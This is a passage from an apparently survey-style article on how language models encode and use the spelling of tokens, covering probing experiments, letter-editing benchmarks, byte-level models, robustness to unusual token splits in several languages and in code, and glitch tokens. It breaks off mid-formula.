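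Probes at the word's own position find letter information earlier. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained linear probes to count how often a letter occurs. In the first layers of Qwen 2.5 3B, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate on individual tokens they had not been trained on. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy stayed below 80 percent. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), information about the letter counts of whole words rose sharply within the first two or three layers of a larger Qwen 2.5 model.

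Counts are a problematic measure, however. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found that word length, repeated letters and the choice of letter help to predict the count. For example, a word that contains the same letter three times must be fairly long, and that letter is often an e. In their first counting test, probes beat predictors based on such shortcuts in only 2 of 16 models. After they redesigned the test to remove the shortcuts, probes beat the predictors in at least 14. Some of the 90 percent in Datta's experiment may therefore come from properties other than spelling.

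#### Letters on request

Acharya and colleagues also compared the two positions directly in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on a word's own tokens in a neutral sentence that doesn't ask about letters, and at the end of a prompt that asks for a particular letter of the word. They then subtracted the accuracy expected from simple properties of the word, such as its length and its unordered set of letters.

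Every model had information about a word's first and last letters at the word's own tokens. The embedding already contained 73 percent of this information for the last letter and just over half for the first. The amount of information did not grow reliably with model size.

At the answer position, the profile again had two parts. The first, a bump at about 10 percent of the network's depth, was similar in all models. The second, a rise in the second half of the network, appeared mainly when the prompt asked for the letter and was much stronger in larger models. For the last letter, the score in the smallest Qwen3 model was 26 points above the baseline at the answer position and 31 points above it at the word itself. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the score was 43 points above the baseline at the answer position and 34 at the word.

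The early bump probably comes from attention heads copying information from the word to a nearby position. Acharya and colleagues don't know what produces the later signal. The model could be computing the letter, combining information from several tokens, or converting information it already has into a form that a linear probe can read.

Their figure for the last letter may also overstate what embeddings contain. They tested the probes on new words, but those words could end in tokens the probes had seen in training. A probe that has learned that the token "ing" ends in g will be right about many new words without learning anything general about g. Hiraoka and Inui avoided this problem by testing on new tokens.

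### Does a token "contain" its spelling?

Each token has its own embedding, so a table could trivially match every embedding to the correct spelling, but it would show nothing about the model. Testing a probe on tokens it wasn't trained on measures more narrowly whether tokens that share a letter also have something in common in their embeddings. The result depends on what the probe has to predict and which of the model's representations it uses.

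| Experiment | What the probe has to name | Where it looks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sato and Sasano | Whether a letter is present | GPT-J embeddings | 84.0%, with 50% by chance |
| Hiraoka and Inui | The letter at a given position | Embeddings of four models | Over 80% for the first letter in three models, lower for later letters |
| Hiraoka and Inui | The next letter | Position where it is due | Almost perfect only in late layers |
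| Datta and colleagues | How often a letter occurs | The token itself, early layers | Over 90% in Qwen 2.5 3B |

Whether a token contains a given letter is a yes-or-no question, so a probe can score well by combining weak clues, without any information about order. Naming the fourth letter requires the order and has 26 possible answers. An embedding that recorded a rough set of letters, and the first letter most clearly, could produce both kinds of result. Such an embedding could also explain how Itzhak and Levy recovered some complete spellings, because their probe was a small language model of letters, trained on 32,000 spelled tokens, and could fill gaps with likely sequences.

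A model may also store spellings that can't be read from its embeddings. If its MLPs store the letters of each token as a separate fact, as they might store the capital of a country, a probe trained on the embeddings of other tokens can't find them. This is consistent with a result from Liu and colleagues. Training all of T5-XXL's parameters to spell, instead of only part of the model, raised accuracy from 65 to 90 percent on the rarest half of words, but only from 66 to 68 percent on the most common words. Rare words consist of tokens that also occur in other training words, but common words are mostly single tokens, and training on one apparently does little to help the model spell another.

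Hiraoka and Inui found that removing the 100 MLP neurons that contributed most to the first or second letter only modestly harmed Llama 3's spelling, while removing those for later letters harmed it more. This is indirect evidence that the model relies more on its MLPs for later letters.

#### Changing a token's first letter

In a post on the forum LessWrong, MW and JB, in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, describe an intervention that tests whether GPT-J uses the first-letter information in its embeddings. They trained a linear probe for each letter and used its weights as a direction w in the space of embeddings. Then they pushed a token's embedding e away from the direction of its own first letter:

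e′ = e − k (e · w / ‖w‖²) w

Setting k = 1 removes the component along w entirely, yet GPT-J still gave the correct first letter for about 94.5 percent of tokens. At k = 2, which reverses the component, it was wrong for 25.2 percent. As k increased further, GPT-J's answer eventually changed for most tokens. The new answer was the word's second letter in 42 percent of cases and its third in 24 percent, so the embedding evidently carries information about later letters too.

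GPT-J often still defined a word correctly after it stopped naming the right first letter. For "hatred", it already named "a" as the first letter at k = 2, but it still defined the word as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" at k = 10. MW and JB also added the direction of a randomly chosen letter to 100 tokens, with three letters for each, and GPT-J named the new letter about 94 percent of the time. When they added the direction for M to "body", GPT-J answered that the word began with M, and its definition did not change.

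This is good evidence that GPT-J uses these directions to identify a token's first letter, and that it can do so largely independently of the word's meaning. The directions can't be its only source, since removing the component rarely changed the answer. It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. Linear probes identified the first letter for 98.7 percent of GPT-J's tokens, but MW and JB scored them on the whole alphabetic vocabulary, presumably including the tokens used for training. Hiraoka and Inui report that linear probes failed on the embeddings of their four models, which is why they used nonlinear ones. A separate intervention would be needed to test how models identify later letters, where embedding probes do worst.

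## Why do models fail at letters, and how much of the failure remains?

Language models became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into str, aw and berry, as Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. To answer immediately, the model has to retrieve the number of r's in each token (one, none and two) and add them up in a single pass through its layers.

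Counting letters is much easier for a model if it spells the word first. It writes each letter as a separate token, so it has to retrieve only one letter at a time. Attention heads can then find a given letter, such as r, by matching tokens, and if the model also writes a running count, it never has to add more than one. Many current models "think" by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them room to spell.

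A model may miscount letters for several reasons. The letters may be missing from the input, or the model may have learned them but fail to retrieve them. It may also count badly or lose track of positions, even when every letter is a separate token.

### Editing letters and editing words

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) is a benchmark of 14 tasks, most of which come in pairs. One task in each pair requires an operation on the letters of a word, and the other requires the same operation on the words of a sentence. If a model can delete a word but not a letter, it must be failing for some reason other than misunderstanding the instruction.

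The table gives an example of each task. Ten of the examples follow *StochasTok* (2025), and the four on replacing and swapping are illustrations in the same style. The scores come from Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *One Byte, One Token*, compared the open model Qwen3.8 27B with a version they had converted to bytes. The scores shown are the original model's, without thinking, on 400 items per task.

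| Task | Example | Answer | Qwen3.8 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spell | Spell out "there" | t h e r e | 100% |
| Join letters | Write the word t h e r e | there | 100% |
| Find a letter | Is there a c in "there"? | No | 83.8% |
| Find a word | Is "the" in "the sky is blue"? | Yes | 100% |
| Compare spelling | Closer in spelling to "happy": glad or apply? | apply | 68.0% |
| Compare meaning | Closer in meaning to "happy": glad or apply? | glad | 95.8% |
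| Insert a letter | Add b after every e in "there" | thebreb | 21.2% |
| Insert a word | Add "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue" | the is sky is blue | 98.0% |
| Delete a letter | Delete every e in "there" | thr | 67.5% |
| Delete a word | Delete every "the" in "the sky is blue" | sky is blue | 96.8% |
| Replace a letter | Replace every e in "there" with a | thara | 37.2% |
| Replace a word | Replace "sky" with "sea" in "the sky is blue" | the sea is blue | 96.5% |
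| Swap letters | Swap t and r in "there" | rhete | 11.0% |
| Swap words | Swap "sky" and "blue" in "the sky is blue" | the blue is sky | 76.8% |

On the four editing tasks, the model averages 92 percent when editing words and 34 percent when editing letters. Its overall score is 75.2 percent without thinking and 89.4 percent with it (on 100 items per task). Thinking raises its score on inserting a letter from 21.2 to 85 percent.

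The 89.4 percent score probably understates the model's ability, because Zhang and colleagues limited the length of its answers. With thinking, its score for deleting a word fell to 64 percent, and 36 of the 100 answers hit the limit. It scored 67 percent for comparing spellings, where 33 answers hit the limit. These cut-off answers could account for about 5 of the 10.6 points between 89.4 and 100 percent.

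One-step letter editing has improved little since the 2024 results. In those results, Command-R+, an open model with 104 billion parameters, scored 72 percent on deleting letters, and its scores for inserting letters and inserting words differed by 72.8 points. For Qwen3.8 27B without thinking, the difference is 76.8 points. The two tests may have used different prompts, and Command-R+ is about four times as large as the Qwen model. Still, most of the progress since 2024 seems to come from letting models write out their steps.

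### Putting the letters into the input

The most direct way to measure the effect of hiding letters from a model is to train similar models on tokens and on letters. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this at five sizes, training one model of each size on ordinary tokens and another on single bytes, which for English text are single letters. After fine-tuning, the byte model with 3 billion parameters scored 99.9 percent on CUTE, while the token model of the same size scored 80.8 percent. Even the smallest byte model, with 200 million parameters, scored 99.2 percent.

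The gap probably exists mainly because tokens hide letters, but the models also differed in other ways. A byte model runs through its layers about four times as often as a token model for the same text, and Wang and colleagues gave the byte models two training aids that the token models lacked. Byte models also write their answers letter by letter, which may help with editing as much as reading letters does.

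*Broken Tokens?* avoids these differences by changing only the input of a finished model. Zheng and colleagues gave the same Llama 3.1 8B model either ordinary tokens or single characters, without any further training:

| Task | Ordinary tokens | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials form a given string | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the correct description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |

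Seeing the letters evidently helps, but the model still miscounted in more than a quarter of cases when every letter was visible. The large gain on code is harder to explain, since describing what a program does rarely depends on spelling. The longer input also gives the model more positions at which to compute, which may contribute.

In the same study, the model's CUTE score fell from 68.0 to 52.7 percent when it received single characters. Six of the 14 CUTE tasks concern whole words and gain nothing from visible letters, so they may have pulled down the average. Edman and colleagues tested the letter tasks separately on random strings of consonants, which tokenizers split into tokens averaging 1.6 characters, compared with 5.4 for the normal test words. Models did at least as well on these strings as on real words in every task except joining letters, where Llama 3 70B sometimes turned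 c q n r w into "conquer". *EXECUTE* (2025), which extends CUTE to other languages, similarly reports that models did better in languages with less training text, apparently because they had learned fewer patterns that interfered with the tasks.

#### Embeddings that include the spelling

Rabe and colleagues kept the ordinary tokens and added their letters to the embeddings. They gave each of the 256 possible bytes a learned vector and combined the vectors of a token's first 16 bytes:

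e_chars = (1/α) Σ R_i b_i

e_bee = ½ (e_tok + e_chars)

Here b_i is the vector of the token's i-th byte, and R_i rotates it by an angle that depends on the byte's position in the token, so "tar" and "rat" get different results. The constant α keeps the spelling part about as large as the normal embedding e_tok. The model receives the average of the two, which adds no tokens to the input.

Researchers trained pairs of models on identical data, supplying the letters to only one model in each pair. In the largest pair, with about 0.8 billion parameters, the letters raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6 to 27.4 percent, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3 to 16.2 percent. Even with the letters, this small model still got most answers wrong on both tasks. Neither model reversed a single word correctly, and they usually wrote the word forwards, such as "wheat" instead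 of "taehw".

The new embeddings also slightly improved the prediction of ordinary text, by about as much as 8 percent more training computation would have. Most of this improvement must come from something other than correct spelling, because almost three quarters of it remained in a control experiment that gave each token the spelling of another, randomly chosen token. The test loss (the model's average prediction error) was 2.912 with normal embeddings, 2.901 with wrong spellings and 2.897 with correct spellings.

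### Knowing the letters but not using them

Qwen3.8 27B spelled every test word correctly, so it had learned their letters. Yet when asked whether a word contained a given letter, it was wrong 16 percent of the time. Spelling lets the model retrieve the letters one at a time, while a yes-or-no answer requires it to check all of them before it writes anything.

Datta and colleagues argue that models compute the right count and then suppress it. They asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word, with 1, 2 and 3 equally often the correct answer. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly. However, a linear probe on the word's last token recovered the right count more than 80 percent of the time. Measured with the logit lens, the last layer of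 Qwen 2.5 3B raised the probability of the model's default answer by about 30 percent.

This is good evidence that the last layers promote a default answer, but weaker evidence that they override a finished count. Datta and colleagues ran the logit lens only on prompts that the models got wrong, so a wrong answer had to overtake the right one at some layer. Their probes may also have relied partly on word length and other shortcuts, as the previous section explained.

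Some properties of a word may not exist in the model until it has to answer a question about them. Acharya and colleagues trained a probe to predict a word's length. At the word's own tokens, the probe did no better than a baseline that used only the word's set of letters. At the position where the model had to answer a question about length, the probe beat that baseline by 38 points.

If models work out a word's length by combining its tokens when asked, they should make more mistakes on words with more tokens. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Without thinking or examples, the models gave the correct length for 97.7 percent of single-token English words but only 46.2 percent of words with six or more tokens. For instance, Gemma 4 31B counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and is split into three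 tokens (unde, cl, ared).

Hidden letters alone would not produce this pattern, because all the letters of a single-token word are hidden, so such words should be among the hardest. Models have probably memorized the lengths of common tokens and make mistakes when combining them. But words with many tokens are also longer and rarer, and Larni and colleagues did not separate the effects of token count, length and rarity.

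### Counting when nothing is hidden

Models also miscount things that are fully visible in their input. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small Llama and Qwen models how many times a word is repeated in a list. The models were often wrong, although the task doesn't involve letters. Linear probes recovered the right count almost perfectly at every layer after the embedding. An MLP about nine tenths of the way through the network then replaced it with a fixed wrong answer, and removing that MLP changed the output. The miscounting may therefore be another failure to use information the model already has.

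Larger models have had trouble with counting too. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that leading models could reliably count how often one word appeared in a paragraph but did considerably worse when counting several words at once. The paper suggests that such tasks may be tedious more than difficult, and that models make a mistake partway through.

Chinese is another useful test because about 64 percent of Qwen3.8's tokens in Chinese text are single characters. Zhang and colleagues asked the model to count characters, find their positions and reverse strings. Without thinking, it scored between 6 and 23 percent on four such tasks, and the byte version did only somewhat better. With thinking, the original model scored between 59 and 96 percent. Access to individual characters is evidently not enough for the model to answer immediately, but it can mostly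 do these tasks when it writes out the steps.

### What newer models still get wrong

Larni and colleagues' results from October 2026 suggest that the simplest letter tasks are nearly solved. With four examples in the prompt, most configurations of the models with at least 27 billion parameters, and of some smaller ones, scored above 90 percent on finding a letter, recognizing palindromes and stating a word's length. Accuracy improved with scale. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on word length rose from 69.8 percent at 2 billion parameters to 95.8 percent at 27 billion. Datta and colleagues found no such improvement between 2 and 9 billion parameters, but they tested older models and a different kind of count.

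Thinking does not always help. Qwen3.6 27B recognized palindromes correctly 95.2 percent of the time without it and 88.6 percent with it. In the hardest task, models had to extract the text between two given character positions in a document of several hundred words. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, got 6.75 percent right. A short program does this perfectly, and Larni and colleagues recommend using one.

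Evidence on the leading closed models is thinner. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 answered the plain "strawberry" question correctly but still failed on some small variations. Gemini failed when the researchers misspelled the word with an extra r and added a remark in parentheses. They suspect that developers trained models on the famous question itself, in which case a correct answer to it proves little. But they selected these failures by hand, and the companies have since released much stronger models, so the examples don't show how often today's models fail.

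### From letters to sounds

A model that learns only from text has to infer pronunciation from spelling, and tokens hide much of the spelling. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of six models for three tasks:

- Decide whether two words rhyme. They used 400 pairs and excluded rhymes with the same last three letters, so "night" and "kite" qualify but "nation" and "station" do not.
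- Predict a word's sequence of speech sounds.
- Predict its number of syllables.

The probes recovered some information about rhymes, syllable counts and speech sounds, usually best in the early and middle layers. The best result for rhymes was 80.8 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes explained up to 71 percent of the variation in syllable counts but only 39 percent for speech sounds. The 39 percent figure is hard to interpret because the probe had to predict arbitrary code numbers for the sounds, and sounds with neighboring numbers need not be similar.

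Liao and Shi put slashes between the letters of words, as in b/o/y, to make the tokens finer. This raised the best rhyme score from 66.2 to 79.1 percent for GPT-2 and from 79.8 to 85.1 percent for Llama 3.1. But when they asked models directly whether words rhymed, the slashes did not reliably help.

They also measured how badly a tokenizer's cuts match a word's syllables. For a word with n places where a cut is possible,

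STAD = (1/n) Σ |b_i − c_i|

where b_i is 1 if the tokenizer cuts at place i and c_i is 1 if a syllable ends there. "Musical" has six such places. Its syllables are mu, si and cal, so if a tokenizer produces mus and ical, the two disagree at three places and the score is 0.5.

Probes did better on words with a score of 0, where every token is exactly one syllable, than on words above 0.25. In Llama 3.1, they explained up to 94 percent of the variation in syllable counts for the first group and 79 percent for the second. But a probe can get the right answer for the first group by counting tokens. This shortcut doesn't work for speech sounds, where the corresponding results were 39 and 35 percent. Where the tokenizer cuts a word probably matters, but much less than the syllable results suggest.

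Liao and Shi fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, without changing its tokenizer, to write words in the International Phonetic Alphabet before reasoning about them. The training data contained 1,200 pronunciation exercises and 3,000 general conversations. The model improved on all three tasks but lost about one point each on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The method works much like spelling out "strawberry" before counting its letters, because both put the hidden information into the text.

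### Perception or understanding?

Edman and colleagues conclude that models don't fully understand their tokens. Datta and colleagues go further and suggest that if models can't solve such elementary tasks, their more complex reasoning may have an unreliable basis.

The other view is that models fail at letters because of limits on what they can perceive. Similarly, someone who has learned English only by ear may know what a strawberry is without knowing how many r's the word contains. Wang and colleagues attribute their byte models' success partly to better perception of the input.

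For the meaning of words, this second view has much better support. Qwen3.8 27B chose the word closer in meaning 95.8 percent of the time, but the word closer in spelling only 68 percent. In the GPT-J experiment described earlier, changing the first letter that the model assigned to a word usually left the model's definition of the word intact. It is also doubtful that failures with letters show poor reasoning in general. Qwen3.8 27B solved 92.8 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, though it could write out its work in the answer.

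But perception can't explain why Llama 3.1 miscounted letters that it received one by one, or why models miscount repeated words. In these cases, the models fail to carry out a procedure reliably without writing down the steps, and the same problem may well affect other tasks that require exact tracking. Models also show poor judgment when they can spell a word perfectly but answer a question about its letters without spelling it first.

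## Does a word keep its meaning when it is cut up differently?

A simple way to test whether meaning depends on tokens is to give a trained model the same text, split differently. If the model's understanding were independent of its tokenizer, its answers wouldn't change. In English, the answers of good models change fairly little. The usual tokens matter more for weaker models, other languages and some individual words.

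### How much performance survives

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng and colleagues tested three open models on 20 benchmarks, ranging from general knowledge to mathematics. They either split each question's canonical tokens further at random or split the whole question into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
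| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models with the highest normal scores also kept the largest share of those scores. But these percentages overstate how well the weaker models did, because 11 of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and guessing earns points too. On the harder half of a science test called ARC, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0 to 32.4 percent when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42 percent of its score, but guessing among four answers would give about 25 percent accuracy. The averages also hide some large drops, such as Qwen's fall from 72.4 to 45.8 percent on the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

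Performance generally declined as the splits became finer. Zheng and colleagues varied the fineness with BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, and measured it by comparing the length of each result with that of the canonical version. All three models did better, relative to their normal scores, when they wrote out an answer than when they picked an option. The models wrote their answers in canonical tokens even after an oddly split question, which may have helped by giving them some familiar text to continue from.

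A different split can also improve the answers. Apart from the letter tasks described earlier, the largest gain was in arithmetic. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as 1, 000, 000, accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent, so the model could evidently do much more of this arithmetic than it did with its usual split. Grouping from the right gives each group a fixed place value (units, thousands, millions), whereas grouping from the left makes the place value depend on the length of the number.

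### Why base models write nonsense

The three models in the table are instruction-tuned: after learning to predict text, they were trained further on requests paired with good responses. Base models, which lack this second stage, did far worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave them requests split into single characters, at most 32 percent of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. One began its response to a recipe request with "I aam glade tio hear".

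The reply is garbled but polite and roughly on topic, which suggests that the base model understood at least part of the request. Zheng and colleagues checked this with two tests on Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, the model had to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0 percent. In the second, the models were given a misspelled word in its canonical tokens and the correct spelling in non-canonical tokens, and had to choose which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2 percent of the time and the tuned model 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

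Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models recognize the words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues text in the style of its prompt, so it produces more misspellings, but an instruction-tuned model has learned to write a clean response whatever the request looks like.

Their training experiments support this explanation. After they fine-tuned a small Llama base model on requests and responses, it replied to requests split into single characters in mostly normal English, and 79 percent of the words were on the list of common ones. When they removed the markers that separate request from response, the share was 7 percent. When they kept the markers but replaced the requests with the first part of an ordinary passage, it was 18 percent. The model apparently has to learn that the request and the response are different kinds of text.

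The result of the misspelling test is also what we would expect if the model processes typos and odd splits in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2 often turns both into an internal state close to that of the intended word, after which there may be little left to distinguish a typo from an odd split.

### Rebuilding words from characters

Yang and colleagues looked inside the models to explain this tolerance, in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave three instruction-tuned models text in single characters and compared the hidden state at each character with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary. They then counted how many of the text's canonical tokens turned up among the five best matches at any position. The recovery score at layer ℓ is

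R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

T is the set of distinct canonical tokens in the text, and P(ℓ) is the set of all top-five matches in layer ℓ. Suppose a question consists of the canonical tokens What, _is, _natural, _gas and a question mark. If four of them appear among the matches, the score is 0.8.

The measure is lenient because it counts a token even if it appears far from its own letters. A stricter version that counts only matches at the token's own characters gave slightly lower scores but the same pattern across layers. The next table shows results for the easier half of the ARC science test, with the recovery score from each model's best layer.

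| Model | Accuracy with canonical tokens | Change with single characters | Recovery score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers. Llama recovers about a quarter of them early and most of the rest much later, possibly too late to be useful.

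#### Two interventions

To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. For each canonical token t, they took the vector w that the unembedding step uses for t and subtracted its contribution from the hidden state h at each of the token's characters:

h ← h − (h · w) w

If w has length 1, this removes the component of h along w. The removal ran from a chosen layer through the last. Starting in the early layers, where words first become recoverable, lowered accuracy substantially in all three models, while starting later did little harm. In Llama, removing only the quarter of tokens that appear early still had a large effect.

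Intervening earlier also alters more layers, so some of the difference may come from the number of layers altered rather than the timing. Still, the late interventions show that once the model has used the words, it no longer depends on them at those positions.

In the other intervention, Yang and colleagues blocked the assembly itself by preventing the characters of each canonical token from attending to one another, while leaving all other attention intact. Accuracy again fell sharply when the blocking began in the early layers and much less when it began later. Blocking only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores in every model.

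In one example, the model received "What is the capital of France?" as single characters and gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When attention was blocked only among the letters of "France", the probability of "Paris" dropped to 0.18, followed by "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The top answers were still capital cities, but the model could no longer reliably identify the country. Later positions could still attend to each letter separately, but that evidently wasn't enough to recover the word.

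#### Back to the original vocabulary

These results suggest that models can handle new splits because they convert the pieces back into the units they learned in training, so the later layers receive something close to their usual input. If so, a word's meaning still depends on the original vocabulary, and a model's ability to handle other splits is not evidence that meaning is independent of the tokenizer.

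This account fits Gemma better than Qwen. Qwen lost almost no accuracy, yet its recovery score for tokens of five or more characters was only 0.39. Like the logit lens, the method may miss words that Qwen stores in a different format or as units outside its vocabulary.

Recovery doesn't predict accuracy across model families either. Mistral 7B had a recovery pattern similar to Qwen's, but its accuracy fell by 58.4 points to 25.1 percent, about what guessing would give. Within a family, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy. Qwen 2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. But larger models are better at most things, so this comparison can't show that recovery was the reason.

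### Other languages

English is an easy case, since tokenizers and training text both favor it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages on six benchmarks. The figures are average losses relative to each model's normal score.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
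| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In the English experiments, Llama 3.1 8B had lost about 12 percent with random splits, though the benchmarks and splitting method were somewhat different. As the splits became finer, the performance of Qwen and Gemma declined relatively little in English, French and Russian, but more in Basque and Dutch. Llama's performance declined substantially even in French, German and Portuguese.

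Non-canonical splits usually make the text longer, and the extra length might cause some of the loss in accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated a multilingual version of ARC with splits that had almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one. They report that the loss largely persisted, but by their figures it was smaller than with unrestricted random splits, which lowered every model's accuracy by more than 6 points on the same benchmark. With splits up to 5 percent longer than the canonical version, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points across 24 languages. Hungarian lost 7.8 points and English 0.1, while French gained slightly. Moving the boundaries lowers accuracy by itself, but much of the loss seems to come with the extra length, or with the larger number of words that a finer split disturbs.

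Ghosh and Jyothi also conclude that models are more sensitive to a new split in languages that the tokenizer normally splits into many pieces, but their regression compares questions within each language. In English, models were more likely to answer a question incorrectly under a new split if it had more tokens per word. This relationship was much weaker in Basque and Italian.

The main comparison leaves out nine heavily split languages, and the results for some of them suggest the opposite. Qwen3's tokenizer already cuts Telugu almost into single characters, so there are few other ways to split it. Switching to single characters lowered Qwen3's accuracy only from 42.7 to 42.0 percent. Gemma's vocabulary contains longer Telugu tokens, and its accuracy dropped from 44.8 to 36.0 percent. This makes sense if a model depends on the units it was trained with, because a model trained on Telugu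 in small pieces loses little when the pieces get slightly smaller.

Ghosh and Jyothi also tested whether the hidden states change. They took the final state of a sentence and looked for the most similar final state among sentences in another language. The closest match was the correct translation more often with canonical tokens than with random splits or single characters. Accuracy fell most for Thai and relatively little for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This is weaker evidence about meaning than the benchmark results, because a final-layer state mainly serves to predict the next token, and a new split can change that prediction without changing the sentence's meaning.

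### Harmless changes to code

Models don't normally receive text in non-canonical tokens, but small edits to the text can have a similar effect. Programming languages ignore most spaces, for example, but adding one can change how the code is tokenized. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) tested nine models on Java and Python programs with 24 kinds of edits that leave a program's behavior unchanged. Six changed the style of names, such as from sortedLst to sorted_lst, and 18 added spaces.

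In one example, a model mistranslated a program containing ".factorial", naming the function "comb" in one place and "combin" in another. The tokenizer had split ".factorial" into .factor and ial. Adding a space after the dot changed the tokens to . and _factorial, and the model then translated the program correctly.

As this example shows, an edit can help or hurt, so much of the effect cancels out in average accuracy. Averaged over the models, no edit changed accuracy by more than 2.9 points. Li and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity, the share of edited programs for which a model's result switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Sensitivity averaged 9.3 percent for edits to names and 8.3 percent for edits to spaces. The largest models were usually less sensitive to spaces, but even the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, switched in about 6 percent of cases.

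The earlier experiments changed only the tokens, but these edits also change the text, so the tokenizer may not have caused all of the switches. Some of the edited text is also very rare. An empty pair of parentheses appeared about 144 million times in Java code on GitHub, but the same pair with a space inside appeared only 195,000 times. Adding that space was among the most disruptive edits, and the hidden states with and without it stayed dissimilar even in the middle layers, where most of the other edits made little difference.

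The best evidence that tokens matter comes from comparing programs where an edit changed how at least one name was split with programs where it didn't. When the edit changed naming style, DeepSeek-Coder 33B switched in 10.8 percent of the programs with a changed split and 6.6 percent of those without. The other two large models showed the same difference. But programs with many names are more likely to have a changed split and may also be harder, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the tokenizer's effect.

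### Training on random splits

If models are sensitive to new splits because they have learned only one, training them on several should help. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about words, such as which one contains the most b's. After training on canonical tokens alone, the model answered 94.0 percent of test questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the questions were split randomly. Adding random splits to the training reduced this drop to 11.7 points with one extra split for every ten tokens, and to 0.5 points with one for every two. Accuracy on canonical questions did not fall.

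Steger and colleagues also compared the hidden states for common English words split into canonical and non-canonical tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning did not bring the two states for a word closer together than in the original model. Fine-tuning on random splits did, especially in the deeper layers, so a word's state depended less on how it was split. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model preserved the word's meaning, because the states of different words might also have moved closer together, and the training questions were about letters rather than meaning.

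A model can adapt a little to random tokenization without further training. When Steger and colleagues put ten solved examples with canonical tokens in the prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.3 percent on questions split into random tokens. When they split the examples randomly too, it scored 81.8 percent. The improvement was much smaller on general benchmarks.

Steger and colleagues found that training a small model from scratch with random splits made it worse at predicting canonical text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 29.8 to 53.1. This is partly because the model also has to predict non-canonical tokens, which leaves less probability for the canonical ones. During fine-tuning, developers can avoid this by randomly splitting only the questions and keeping the answers canonical.

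The benefit is less clear for questions about meaning. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned a model on English science questions, each split in 30 different ways, and tested it in all the languages they studied. Accuracy rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent on randomly split questions and from 78.3 to 81.8 percent on questions with the canonical split. The model did not become noticeably less dependent on the canonical split, because the relative loss from random splits was 8.5 percent before the training and 8.6 percent after.

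### Tokens that a model has barely learned

Sometimes a model has learned almost nothing about a string's canonical token. Developers often build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model, so a string may be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but hardly appear in training. The best-known example is _SolidGoldMagikarp, a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Such "glitch tokens" can make a model write nonsense or fail to repeat the string.

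Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these tokens from a model's weights. Many models have separate tables for input and output embeddings. In these, a token that never appears in the training text never gets a useful update to its input embedding, which stays small or shrinks towards zero, so an unusually short vector is a warning sign. Other models use one table for both purposes. Training then pushes all the tokens that are never the right prediction in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, to get a reference vector u, and computed for every token's embedding e

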